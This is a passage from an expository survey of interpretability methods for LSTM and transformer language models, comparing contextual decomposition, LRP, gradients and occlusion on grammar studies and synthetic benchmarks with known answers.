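Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, include CD-T in a software library of 13 circuit-finding methods. They tested six of the methods, including CD-T, across the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. CD-T is one of two methods in the library that don't need each input paired with an altered version. Their implementation uses approximations for the way newer transformers encode word positions and for their gated feed-forward layers, which multiply a signal by a gate. In the gated layers, the approximation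 concerns the cross-terms, the products that the original CD had to assign to either the phrase or its context.

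## What have these decompositions shown about grammar in LSTM language models?

A language model is a network trained to predict the next word of a text. After "The boys near the car", it should prefer "greet" to "greets", even though the nearest noun is singular. LSTM language models usually do, and contextual decomposition (CD) can be used to find which words that choice depends on. In 2019, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes used CD to study how a model chooses the number of verbs and the gender of pronouns. In 2020, Saphra and Lopez used it to measure how strongly pairs of words depend on each other.

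### Choosing which products belong to the phrase

The original CD assigns every product that involves a context word to gamma, the context's part. Jumelet and colleagues argue that this loses too much when one traces a subject's effect on its verb. The verb's form depends only on the subject, but the words in between affect, through the gates, when that information should be used.

In generalised CD, the analyst chooses which cross-terms to include in beta, the phrase's part. The standard list of Jumelet and colleagues adds products in which the signal comes from the phrase and the gate share comes from the context. Products with these roles reversed still go to gamma, the remainder. They took this asymmetry from LRP's signal-take-all rule.

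In the earlier example, a phrase has stored 0.5 before a later word lowers the forget gate from 0.9 to 0.1. The original CD leaves 0.45 in beta, while the standard list leaves 0.05, the amount still in memory. In the two-word network, the standard list gives the same values as signal-take-all: "good" contributes +0.18 to the cell state instead of +0.48, and "not" still contributes −0.38. These add up to the whole cell state, so the interaction between "not" and "good" vanishes. The standard list is suited to tracing where stored information came from, but it hides this kind of interaction and makes a phrase's score depend more on its context.

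Two further lists isolate the biases. In the first, every word goes in gamma and beta starts with the network's initial states, so beta contains only the contributions of the biases and those states, though these are still scaled by gates that the sentence has affected. The second keeps the phrase's products but drops any that include a contribution from a bias.

### Singular as the default number

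Jumelet and colleagues studied a language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units each, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia text. The test sentences came from *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), for which Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues filled fixed templates with varied words to make 600 sentences per condition. The simplest template is "the boy greets the guy". A harder one puts a second noun between subject and verb, as in "the boy near the car greets the guy". Linguists call this noun an attractor because the verb can mistakenly take its number instead of the subject's.

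The network gets a sentence right if it scores the correct verb form above the wrong one. Jumelet and colleagues repeated the comparison with the beta part alone, adding only the final layer's bias. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct form scored higher.

| Subject | Attractor | Full network | Subject's part | Biases only | Subject without bias products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
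| singular | none | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| plural | none | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| singular | singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| singular | plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| plural | singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| plural | plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The contribution that the decomposition assigns to a plural subject is enough to predict the correct verb form. When a singular noun (an "attractor") stands between the subject and the verb, this contribution alone predicts the verb more accurately than the full network does, because the decomposition filters out the attractor's interference. When the attractor is a person's name, as in "the boys near Pat", accuracy rises from 68.9% with the full network to 98.3% with the subject's contribution.

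With singular subjects, by contrast, the subject's part alone predicts the right verb form in only 73.3% of sentences without an attractor, while the full network is always right. Some of the evidence for the singular verb must therefore come from elsewhere. The biases alone favour the singular in most sentences of every kind. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network predicts a singular verb by default and needs explicit evidence to predict a plural one. They report similar results for a second LSTM language model.

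The LSTM defaults to the singular even though the plural forms of the test verbs occurred over five times as often in the training text. The bias of the final layer reflects this frequency and is higher on average for plural verbs. The singular default therefore comes from the LSTM's own weights and works against the final layer's bias toward plurals.

### How much depends on where the bias goes

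These results depend on whether the bias goes first when the linearisation divides a gate. If it does, it receives the whole 0.5 by which a gate is open at zero input. If one averages over all orders, as Jumelet and colleagues do, the phrase, the context and the bias each get about 0.17 of it, so dropping the bias products removes much less. Their appendix gives the results under both conventions, and for the subject without bias products they differ a great deal:

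| Subject | Attractor | All orders | Bias first |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular | none | 69.7 | 7.7 |
| singular | plural | 60.5 | 14.3 |
| plural | none | 100 | 65.7 |
| plural | singular | 100 | 82.7 |

Singular verbs depend more on the biases than plural verbs do in both columns, so the main conclusion holds, though its strength is less certain. With the bias first, a singular noun seems to provide almost no evidence of its own for a singular verb, while with all orders the noun alone is enough in most sentences. The 73.3% for the subject's part in simple sentences also rises to 100% with the bias first, so that gap supports a default only under the all-orders convention.

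### Switching units off

Comparing beta parts leaves the network unchanged, so it is not an intervention. Lakretz and colleagues intervened on the same network, using the same sentences, a few months before the CD study appeared. They set each unit to zero, one at a time, and measured the accuracy again.

Removing either of two units had an exceptionally large effect on accuracy. Without unit 776, accuracy on plural subjects with a singular attractor fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, while accuracy fell by less than 10% in every singular condition. Without unit 988, accuracy on singular subjects with a plural attractor fell from 87.2% to 54.2%, while accuracy in the plural conditions fell little, if at all.

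This does not fit well with a simple reading of the default. If the network predicted the singular merely because nothing had indicated a plural, removing a unit that stores singular number should do little harm. The network evidently stores "singular" explicitly, at least when a plural noun follows. The default may matter more in easy sentences, where neither unit is needed, but other units store number there too. Lakretz and colleagues found ten units that track the number of the most recent noun, and removing them significantly lowered accuracy on the easy sentences.

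One asymmetry fits the idea that singular is the default. When both nouns are plural, removing unit 776 lowers accuracy from 99.0% to 78.3%, but when both are singular, removing either unit has little effect. The support is weak, though, because accuracy with two plural nouns fell by less than 10% when an adverb came before the verb ("the boys near the cars kindly greet").

The same study gives better support to the standard list of cross-terms. It identified a "syntax unit", unit 1150, whose activity stays positive from the subject to the verb and drops right afterwards. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which keeps the subject's number in memory and prevents the attractor's number from being stored. So the subject supplies the stored content, while the network's processing of the later words controls the gates. The original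 CD would attribute part of that gating to the context.

Neither paper changes the biases and runs the network again, which would be the direct test of a default encoded in them.

There is little evidence on whether other networks share this default. Jumelet (2020) presents *diagNNose*, a library that applies CD to any architecture, and tests three transformers on the same sentences with the verb masked. When the sentences had one singular and one plural noun, BERT and RoBERTa did slightly better on plural subjects, and DistilRoBERTa did better on singular ones. All three did worse on plural subjects when the attractor was a person's name, and DistilRoBERTa did much worse (32.4%, against 81.5% for singular subjects). A singular name might cause that without any default. Jumelet shows attributions for only one of these sentences, in which "athletes" contributed too little to outweigh the other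 words.

### Male as the default gender

To study gender, Jumelet and colleagues used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she", with 500 for each combination of male and female nouns. Either pronoun is acceptable in these sentences, so they counted how often "he" scored above "she" instead of measuring accuracy.

| Subject, object | Full network | Subject's part | Object's part | Biases only |
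|---|---|---|---|---|
| male, male | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| male, female | 58.6 | 100 | 47.2 | 100 |
| female, male | 37.0 | 29.2 | 100 | 100 |
| female, female | 1.2 | 77.2 | 88.8 | 100 |

In the last row, each female noun's part mostly favours "he", though the full network almost never does, because the comparison adds the final layer's whole bias to each part. The bias is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which gives "he" an advantage of 1.66. One female noun is often not enough to offset this, but two together can be. Without the final bias, the female nouns' parts favour "he" in about 1% of sentences.

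A head start of 1.66 multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about 5.3. "He" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text, so much of this head start may reflect word frequency. The LSTM also favours "he" internally, since its biases and initial states favour "he" in 92% to 98% of sentences even without the final bias. The default gender is the more common form, whereas the default number, the singular, is not.

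A second set of sentences replaced the gendered nouns with job titles that carry a gender stereotype. The full network preferred "he" in 100% of sentences with two stereotypically male jobs and in 84.6% of those with two stereotypically female jobs. Without the final bias, the contributions of the stereotypically female subjects still favoured "he" about three-quarters of the time. The male default thus usually outweighed female stereotypes, and male stereotypes reinforced it.

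Jumelet and colleagues also conclude that the network correctly resolves which person a pronoun refers to, but their data don't establish this. A network that merely added up the gender of the nouns it had read would show the same pattern, with male nouns favouring "he" and female nouns favouring "she". Jumelet and colleagues report no intervention that would distinguish the two explanations. Under the bias-first convention, the results again point in the same direction, though the male default is slightly weaker.

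### How far two words depend on each other

In *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, Saphra and Lopez keep the original allocation of cross-terms, because the products that it leaves out of the separate scores are what they want to measure. For two non-overlapping sets of words $A$ and $B$, they define decompositional interdependence as

$$DI^t(A, B) = \frac{\lVert \beta^t_{A \cup B} - (\beta^t_A + \beta^t_B) \rVert_2}{\lVert \beta^t_{A \cup B} \rVert_2},$$

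where $\beta^t_A$ is the beta part of the hidden state at step $t$ when $A$ is the chosen phrase. They read it at the later word's position, before the network has had time to forget either word. The numerator is the interaction from "The phrase minus its parts", taken as a vector, and the denominator corrects for the size of the joint contribution. A value of 0 means that the two contributions simply add up.

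For "not" and "good" in the two-word network, the interaction is −0.25 and the joint score is −0.20, so the interdependence is about 1.3. The measure uses vector lengths, which have no sign, so it can't distinguish words that reinforce each other from words that cancel. Cancelling words will also tend to score high because their joint contribution is small.

Saphra and Lopez trained a one-layer LSTM with 400 units on Wikipedia text and ran it on English sentences annotated with grammatical trees. The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links between them in the tree. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the".

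Words closer together in the sentence were more interdependent on average. Because such words are often close in the syntax tree too, Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs at the same distance in the sentence. They also separated open word classes such as nouns from closed ones such as determiners, which are more predictable. Interdependence still broadly fell as syntactic distance grew, most clearly for words further apart in the sentence. They report this only in plots of averages, without numerical values or a significance test, so we know the direction of the effect but not its size. They also caution that the regular structure of English may produce some of the effect.

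The syntactic pattern depends more on how cross-terms are allocated than the default-number result does. Under Jumelet and colleagues' standard list, the interdependence of "not" and "good" would fall from 1.3 to 0, because the product that accounts for the difference would already be assigned to "good". A real LSTM would retain other interactions, but these experiments don't show whether the syntactic pattern would persist. Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that the allocation is a source of error, and a crucial one for their measure. The two parts of a decomposition added up to the network's scores with a mean error below 0.001%, but this doesn't test how CD divides credit between them.

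### Do short phrases help with longer ones?

"Either" predicts an "or" later in the sentence, often after a complete phrase such as "Socrates is mortal". An LSTM could learn this link directly, or it could first learn the phrase and then use it to learn the link. To find out which, Saphra and Lopez generated a corpus of a million random symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000. They inserted 1,000 instances of a rule in which an opening symbol is followed by a filler phrase and then a closing symbol. They used 100 different fillers, ten times each.

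In one version of the corpus, the fillers appeared only inside the rule. In the other, each filler also appeared 1,000 times elsewhere, so the network could memorise it. These extra copies, 100,000 in total and eight symbols each, make up a large part of the second corpus, so the two versions differ in more than how familiar the fillers are.

The network with familiar fillers learned to predict the closing symbol sooner, as long as the test used the same fillers. With new random fillers, it never learned to predict the symbol. An April 2020 preprint of the work, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations*, therefore stresses that high interdependence can hurt generalisation.

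Familiar fillers could speed up learning even if the network doesn't build on known phrases. During training, the error at the closing symbol passes back through the filler to the opening symbol. Unpredictable fillers cause large errors of their own, which can dominate the update and delay learning the rule. Saphra and Lopez confirmed that familiar fillers produced smaller error gradients, so they used CD to look for evidence that this effect could not explain.

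Saphra and Lopez first scored the closing symbol using only the opening symbol's beta part. On this measure, the network trained on familiar fillers learned the link between opening and closing symbols earlier, even when the test used new fillers. They then added the filler's symbols to the phrase one at a time. In the network trained on unfamiliar fillers, the opening symbol alone was enough to give the closing symbol a high probability. In the network trained on familiar fillers, the probability rose substantially with every symbol added. The interdependence between opening symbol and filler was also much higher in that network and grew throughout training. They conclude that LSTMs learn bottom-up, using known short phrases as scaffolding for longer relations.

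The test with new fillers changes the input and confirms, independently of CD, that the network had tied the rule to its fillers. Only CD supports the claim that the network had also learned the link itself, and had done so earlier. The network never outputs the probability computed from the opening symbol's beta part, and allocating the cross-terms differently could change how much the link appears to contribute. Saphra and Lopez did not remove or alter any units to check this claim. They also note that their fillers are predictable only through memorisation and that natural phrases may behave differently.

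### Later tests of interdependence

No study has yet checked decompositional interdependence against a known grammar, as Jumelet and Zuidema did for other interaction methods in 2023. They left out CD-based methods, including Saphra and Lopez's, on the grounds that these allow only adjacent groups of words to interact. But Saphra and Lopez computed decompositional interdependence for words several positions apart, so it could have been tested on the same small LSTMs. However, Jumelet and Zuidema warn that success on artificial languages may not predict success on natural ones.

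Saphra later returned to the question in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), which used Shapley–Taylor interactions instead of CD. These extend Shapley values from single inputs to groups of inputs. The study found stronger interactions within idioms, which the 2020 paper had predicted for phrases such as "piece of cake" but had not tested. Interactions also varied with syntactic distance, but more so in masked language models, which see the words on both sides of a gap, than in models that, like the LSTMs, predict the next word from the preceding ones.

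## Do the methods find the right inputs when the answer is known?

The studies of grammar used CD's scores as evidence about the network without knowing what the correct scores were. A stricter test uses a task in which only certain inputs determine the right answer. An LSTM that solves the task must have used those inputs, so a faithful attribution method should identify them.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

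Arras and colleagues hid two numbers in a sequence and trained LSTMs either to add them or to subtract the second from the first. Each element of the sequence has two slots. The two numbers that count are in the first slot, and all the other elements are fillers, with a random number in the second slot. A short sequence could be

$$\binom{0}{0.7}\;\binom{0.9}{0}\;\binom{0}{0.6}\;\binom{0.8}{0}\;\binom{0}{0.5}.$$

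The correct output is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 for addition and 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for subtraction. The numbers for addition could be positive or negative, with absolute values between 0.5 and 1, while those for subtraction were all positive.

Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single memory cell. The training sequences had 4 to 10 elements and the 2,500 test sequences had 13 or 14. Every network solved its task almost exactly, with a mean squared error below 0.0001 on the test sequences.

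The arithmetic determines the correct attributions. When adding, each number should receive its own value. When subtracting, the first number should receive its value and the second should receive the negative of its value. The table shows the correlation (in %) between the numbers and their attributions, averaged over the 50 networks. A perfect method would score 100 and 100 on addition, and 100 and −100 on subtraction. The last column gives the share of total attribution assigned to the two numbers in the subtraction task.

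| Method | Addition, first | Addition, second | Subtraction, first | Subtraction, second | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | >99.9 | >99.9 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | >99.9 | >99.9 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | >99.9 | >99.9 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
| LRP, absolute value | 7.0 | 12.4 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
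| LRP, equal split | 29.0 | 51.5 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| CD | >99.9 | >99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

The three LRP rules that give relevance to gates fail even the addition test. The proportional rule, for example, put only 18% of the relevance on the two numbers and the rest on fillers. Gradient × input, occlusion, signal-take-all and CD pass the addition test, but only gradient × input and signal-take-all also pass the subtraction test.

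### Why subtraction is harder

A network can add two numbers without tracking their order, because it treats both the same way. To subtract, it must count the first number positively and the second negatively, although both arrive in the same form. The LSTM must therefore use its gates and hidden state to track whether it has already read a number, and process each number accordingly.

Arras and colleagues suspect that CD fails because the gates saturate (stay close to 0 or 1), which makes the linearisation inaccurate, but they did not test this. The shares always add up to the gate's exact value, so any inaccuracy must come from how the linearisation divides that value.

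CD's definitions suggest another reason. The second number's minus sign depends on the number before it, so CD may leave that sign out of the second number's score, even though the test requires it. If so, the test measures something other than what CD is defined to compute.

That can't be the whole explanation, because CD also does badly on the first number, which has no other number before it. The correlation there should be 100 but averages −25.9, with a standard deviation of 39.1 across the 50 networks. The fillers may be part of the problem, since they also count as context. Suppose a network kept its memory because every filler raised the forget gate from 0.5 to nearly 1. CD would credit the bias with 0.5 and the filler with the rest, so each filler would halve the number's part of the memory. After five fillers, only 3% of that part would remain in beta, although the network's memory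 would still hold the full number. The score would then depend more on how many fillers followed than on the number.

Occlusion scores the first number correctly but the second only partly. Arras and colleagues point out that the LSTMs were trained only on sequences with two numbers and may respond oddly when one is missing. Erasing a filler produces an equally unfamiliar input, because every element in the training data has a nonzero value in one of its slots. That may be why about three quarters of occlusion's attribution fell on fillers, which have no effect on the correct answer.

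### How far the arithmetic test generalises

Gradient × input has an advantage in this test. If a network computes exactly $n_a - n_b$, its slopes are 1 and −1, so gradient × input gives $n_a$ and $-n_b$ whatever happens inside the network. The task therefore doesn't test the method's main weakness, which is why it assigned almost no credit to "good" when the tanh was saturated.

The test also suits signal-take-all. In the subtraction task, the first number adds its own value to the result and also causes the network to subtract the next number. The expected attributions include only the first effect, so the test doesn't penalise signal-take-all for giving no credit to the second if it passes through a gate. The same rule failed in the moneybag game, where such an effect did count.

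Arras and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for a method to be trustworthy. It may not even be necessary for CD, if CD fails partly because of what it is designed to measure. Signal-take-all's success on one-cell networks also doesn't guarantee success on larger ones, since its results got worse with more cells in the follow-up experiments in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*.

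### LSTMs built by hand

When an LSTM has been trained to solve a task, we know that it uses the right inputs but not how it uses them. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights by hand so that every step of the computation was known. He tested occlusion, gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP with signal-take-all. He did not test CD but suggested it as a next step.

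The simplest of the four networks decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. It has one memory cell, which goes up by 0.46 for every "a" and down by 0.46 for every "b", while all the gates stay open. Every letter should therefore receive an attribution of the same size, positive for "a" and negative for "b". Gradient × input and integrated gradients produced these attributions, but LRP did not.

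For the string "aabbb", the memory takes the values 0.46, 0.92, 0.46, 0 and −0.46. LRP gives the whole score to the last "b" and nothing to the first four letters, because it works backwards one step at a time and the memory is zero after the fourth letter. A memory of zero receives zero relevance, so LRP has none to pass back to those letters. In exact algebra, the closed formula for relevance in the memory would give each letter relevance of the same size, about 0.43.

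Hao confirmed this by closing the gates slightly, so that the memory no longer returned exactly to zero. He used 1,000 random strings in which the a's and b's balanced at some point.

| Value of the open gates | Accuracy (%) | Strings whose balanced part got no relevance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.982 | 90.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.998 | 99.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.999 | 100.0 | 22.0 |
| above 0.9999 | 100.0 | 98.7 |

The problem comes from the numerical calculation and its stabiliser, not from the rule for gates. With gates at 0.999, the memory after a balanced part was about −0.0005. Hao's stabiliser of 0.001 was twice that size, so it absorbed most of the relevance. The problem should be less severe in practice, because a trained LSTM with many cells will rarely have all of them near zero at once.

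A second fault does involve how the network uses information. Two of the networks look for certain pairs of letters, such as an "a" with a "b" anywhere after it. In the one that counts the pairs, an "a" doesn't add to the count but determines whether a later "b" does. LRP gave relevance to the "b" and none to the "a", much as signal-take-all missed the moneybag. Occlusion found the "a" in "acb", but in "aacb" it gave both a's zero, because removing one leaves the other to complete the pair.

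The other network does the same task by simulating a finite-state automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each letter. At every step, the network clears its memory and stores the new state. For this network, LRP, gradients and gradient × input marked only the last letter, and integrated gradients produced erratic scores. The heatmaps for the two networks have little in common, even though the networks give the same answer for every string.

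To compare the methods numerically, Hao removed letters in order of their attribution until no pair was left. Unlike ordinary sentences, the strings remain valid inputs after each removal. Removing letters in the best possible order takes out 42.7% of a string on average, and removing them in a random order takes out 96.1%.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
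| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |

LRP did best on the fourth network, which reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket should come next. It highlighted the matching opening bracket, while all three gradient-based methods gave zero for every input because the signal was saturated. So the best method depended on how the network did the task, which nobody knows in advance for a trained network. Hao's networks are extreme, since their gates are open to within rounding error, but his results are hard to reconcile with a single ranking of methods for all LSTMs.

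### When the evidence comes early

Arras and colleagues briefly describe an early test on longer sequences by Yang and colleagues (2018). They trained an LSTM to detect whether a random sequence of handwritten digits contained a zero, and verified that the explanation gave the zeros high relevance. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) also varied when the evidence appeared, and found that gradients missed it unless it came near the end of the sequence.

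Their explanation is that gradients shrink as they travel back through time. They argue that, once smaller terms have faded, the slope from one hidden state to the next is roughly

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t.$$

Multiplying this over many steps gives a very small number. But the formula exaggerates the fading, because an LSTM passes its cell state from step to step without applying the output gate or the tanh. Along this route, both factors apply only once, at the end:

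$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} \approx o_T \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_T)\big) \odot \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s.$$

The forget gates then determine how fast the slope fades, as Ismail and colleagues also concluded. With forget gates of 0.95, the slope for content stored 70 steps before the end is 2.8% of the slope for content stored at the last step, compared with 49% with forget gates of 0.99.

Ismail and colleagues used artificial sequences of 100 steps with 100 features each. The values were random noise, except that a block of features was shifted up for one class and down for the other. The block was in the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. The table compares a standard LSTM with one they modified so that each step also receives a weighted mix of all earlier inputs. The overlap measures how well the sizes of the gradients match the sizes of the inputs (1 is a perfect match).

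| Position of the block | Standard LSTM, accuracy (%) | Standard LSTM, overlap | Modified LSTM, accuracy (%) | Modified LSTM, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 steps | 53.4 | 0.000 | 100 | 0.103 |
| Middle 40 steps | 98.6 | 0.000 | 100 | 0.124 |
| Last 30 steps | 100 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.110 |

The first row is weak evidence against gradients because the standard LSTM did little better than guessing. It may not have used the early block, in which case a blank heatmap would be correct. The middle row is stronger evidence, because that network was nearly always right and so must have used the block. However, the overlap depends on the size of the gradients as well as their position, so small gradients everywhere would also score close to zero.

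An experiment on brain scans gives better evidence. The network had to identify which task a person was doing in a scanner, and each recording ended with a rest period that contained no useful information. More than 70% of the inputs that the standard LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. When Ismail and colleagues removed the whole top tenth, the LSTM's accuracy fell by only 2%. It fell by 6% when they instead removed the inputs that the modified network's gradients ranked highest. The standard LSTM evidently relied on inputs that its own gradients ranked low.

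Ismail and colleagues chose the plain gradient to represent more complex methods, including LRP, but their results don't carry over to LRP directly. The gradient can be large at the last steps of a sequence even if they contributed nothing, whereas LRP scores each step by what it left in the memory. If the later steps wrote nothing, an early step receives the whole score, even if only 2.8% of its content remains. LRP could still miss the early evidence when the later steps contain noise, which the experiments do not test.

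### Documents made of other documents

With natural text it is harder to know which words a network should use. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, found two ways to get approximate answers without asking people to label words. They tested an LSTM, a network of gated recurrent units and two quasi-recurrent networks, which combine convolution with gates. The first test also included a purely convolutional network.

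The first test used hybrid documents, made by shuffling the sentences of a set of documents and joining them ten at a time. If the network assigns a hybrid document to a class, the word with the highest attribution should come from a sentence that belonged to an original document of that class. The original documents were Yelp reviews, with two classes, and posts from 20 online discussion groups, with one class per group.

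The second test uses subject–verb agreement. The network reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. The most relevant word should be the subject if the prediction is right, and a noun with the predicted number if it is wrong. Wrong predictions are useful test cases because an explanation that merely looks sensible would point to the true subject.

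The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method's top word was acceptable, for the LSTM only. LRP and DeepLIFT both use signal-take-all for gates. LIMSSE, the paper's own method, runs the network on 3,000 extracts of up to six words and fits a linear model to the scores.

| Method | Yelp | Discussion groups | Agreement, right predictions | Agreement, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
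| LRP | 91 | 79 | 86 | 52 |
| DeepLIFT | 94 | 78 | 85 | 52 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 86 | 57 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 67 | 55 |
| Integrated gradients | 85 | 60 | 78 | 46 |
| Gradient × input | 81 | 59 | 73 | 46 |
| Occlusion, one word | 74 | 60 | 86 | 46 |
| Size of the gradient | 67 | 25 | 63 | 19 |
| Word before the verb | – | – | 66 | 25 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 | 12 |

Yelp separates the methods poorly because most hybrid reviews contain many sentences of the predicted class, so a randomly chosen word counts as correct 70% of the time. The discussion groups are more informative. LRP beat gradient × input by 20 points there, although the two were nearly equal on arithmetic. Integrated gradients did no better than gradient × input, even though it was designed to solve the problem of saturation. Poerner and colleagues suggest that the 50 integration steps they used may have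 been too few for the LSTM.

The methods rank differently on subject-verb agreement. LIMSSE, which scores highest on the discussion groups, barely beats the rule of always choosing the word before the verb. An extract of six words often doesn't include both the subject and the position of the verb, so LIMSSE can't detect that the two are connected. Occlusion does as well as LRP when the model's prediction is right and somewhat worse when it is wrong.

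The cell decomposition of Murdoch and Szlam stays within five points of LRP in all four columns. This makes sense because both methods calculate how much of each word's content remains after the later forget gates. Poerner and colleagues still advise against cell decomposition because it was less consistent on the other networks and ignores information that travels through the hidden state. LRP was more stable, finding the subject in 86% to 91% of cases across the four recurrent networks, while gradient × input ranged from 56% to 81%.

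The arithmetic task is the only test in this section that includes CD. The hybrid-document and agreement tests therefore don't show whether CD finds the right words more often than cell decomposition.

Poerner and colleagues admit that their answers are imperfect. A positive review can contain negative sentences, and a word such as "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb even though it isn't a noun. They therefore advise using the scores to compare methods, not as absolute accuracies. Human labels can also miss words that a network may rely on. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the discussion-group data, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a network could easily learn it as a sign of electronics. One explanation highlighted the name, but the person who labelled the post had not marked it as relevant.

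### Planted shortcuts

A compromise is to keep real text and plant a clue in it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted artificial words into film reviews from SST and IMDB and into Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They argue that results from fully artificial data may not hold for real data. They made three kinds of clue:

- **Single word:** one inserted word determines the label.
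- **Word in context:** the word determines the label only if a second inserted word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two inserted words determine the label by their order.

The training data combined the original texts with copies that had the clue inserted and the label changed to match it. These copies made each dataset 20% larger. A bidirectional LSTM and BERT were then trained on the mixed data. On test texts where only the clue determined the label, the LSTMs reached at least 99.8% accuracy, while LSTMs trained on the original data scored 50%. The LSTMs trained on the mixed data therefore used the clue to classify these texts.

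The score is the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the clue, using the top word for single-word clues and the top two for longer ones. The table gives the results on SST. LIME masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the network's outputs.

| Network and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
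| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BERT, size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

A method that works on one architecture can fail on another. Gradient size is nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically finds only one of the two words. Gradient × input works well for the LSTM and poorly for BERT. Integrated gradients did better on BERT when the baseline was a mask token instead of zeros (0.71 on single words), but still much worse than gradient size. These results come from one training run per network, so small differences mean little, but a gap between 0.29 and 0.99 is unlikely to be chance.

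Easy clues also make a method look better than it is. On the LSTM trained on IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long as SST's sentences, gradient × input always found a single-word clue but scored only 0.35 when the clue was a word in context. Bastings and colleagues did not test LRP or CD. Planted clues that depend on context would suit CD well, because a word that matters only beside another word is an interaction by design.

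### Finding interactions with a known grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema tested interaction methods other than CD on LSTMs with one layer of 20 units. These LSTMs had learned to tell correct strings of an artificial language from slightly altered ones. In one language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. In another, Dyck-2, round and square brackets must be properly nested, so each opening bracket should interact most strongly with the bracket that closes it.

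For every symbol, they ranked its interactions with all the other symbols and noted the position of the correct partner. They scaled the ranks so that 1 means the correct partner always came first, and random scores would give about 0.5.

The results depended heavily on what replaced a symbol when a method removed it. The table shows three of the options for Dyck-2. The first sets the embedding to zero, as most occlusion studies on LSTMs do. The second swaps each bracket for the other type, which keeps the string properly nested. The third draws replacements from correct strings that match the symbols still present. Group ablation removes two symbols together and measures the change in the output, while the two Shapley methods average over many combinations of symbols.

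| Method | Zero embedding | Swapped brackets | Sampled replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | not tested |

Integrated Hessians, which apply integrated gradients twice to measure how one input changes another's contribution, never reached a perfect score on this language. The Shapley methods barely beat chance with zero embeddings but were almost perfect with swapped brackets. The network was the same in both cases, so a poor score doesn't show that the network failed to learn the interaction.

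This supports Arras and colleagues' objection to occlusion on the subtraction task, which is that the zeros it substitutes for inputs are unlike anything the network saw in training. It also favours replacing inputs with samples, as Jin and colleagues do, at least when the sampling model is good. For Dyck-2, Jumelet and Zuidema could generate all the correct strings up to a certain length and sample from them exactly, which is impossible for English.

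The zero embedding did much better on English. The test used RoBERTa, a transformer trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on in the grammatical tree. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.746 with zero embeddings and 0.696 with replacement words sampled jointly from a large corpus, although that sampling ignored the words still present in the sentence. The grammatical tree is only a guess at which interactions RoBERTa uses, so a lower score could mean that the method is worse or that the network relies on something else.

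## Do the methods beat gradients and occlusion on real sentences?

The correct attribution for a real sentence is unknown, so researchers judge explanations indirectly, usually by removing the words that a method ranks highest and measuring how the network's accuracy changes. In the tests of this kind that included LRP and contextual decomposition (CD), both beat gradients at finding the words behind a correct prediction, provided LRP used the signal-take-all rule, but neither beat occlusion.

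### Deleting words in order of relevance

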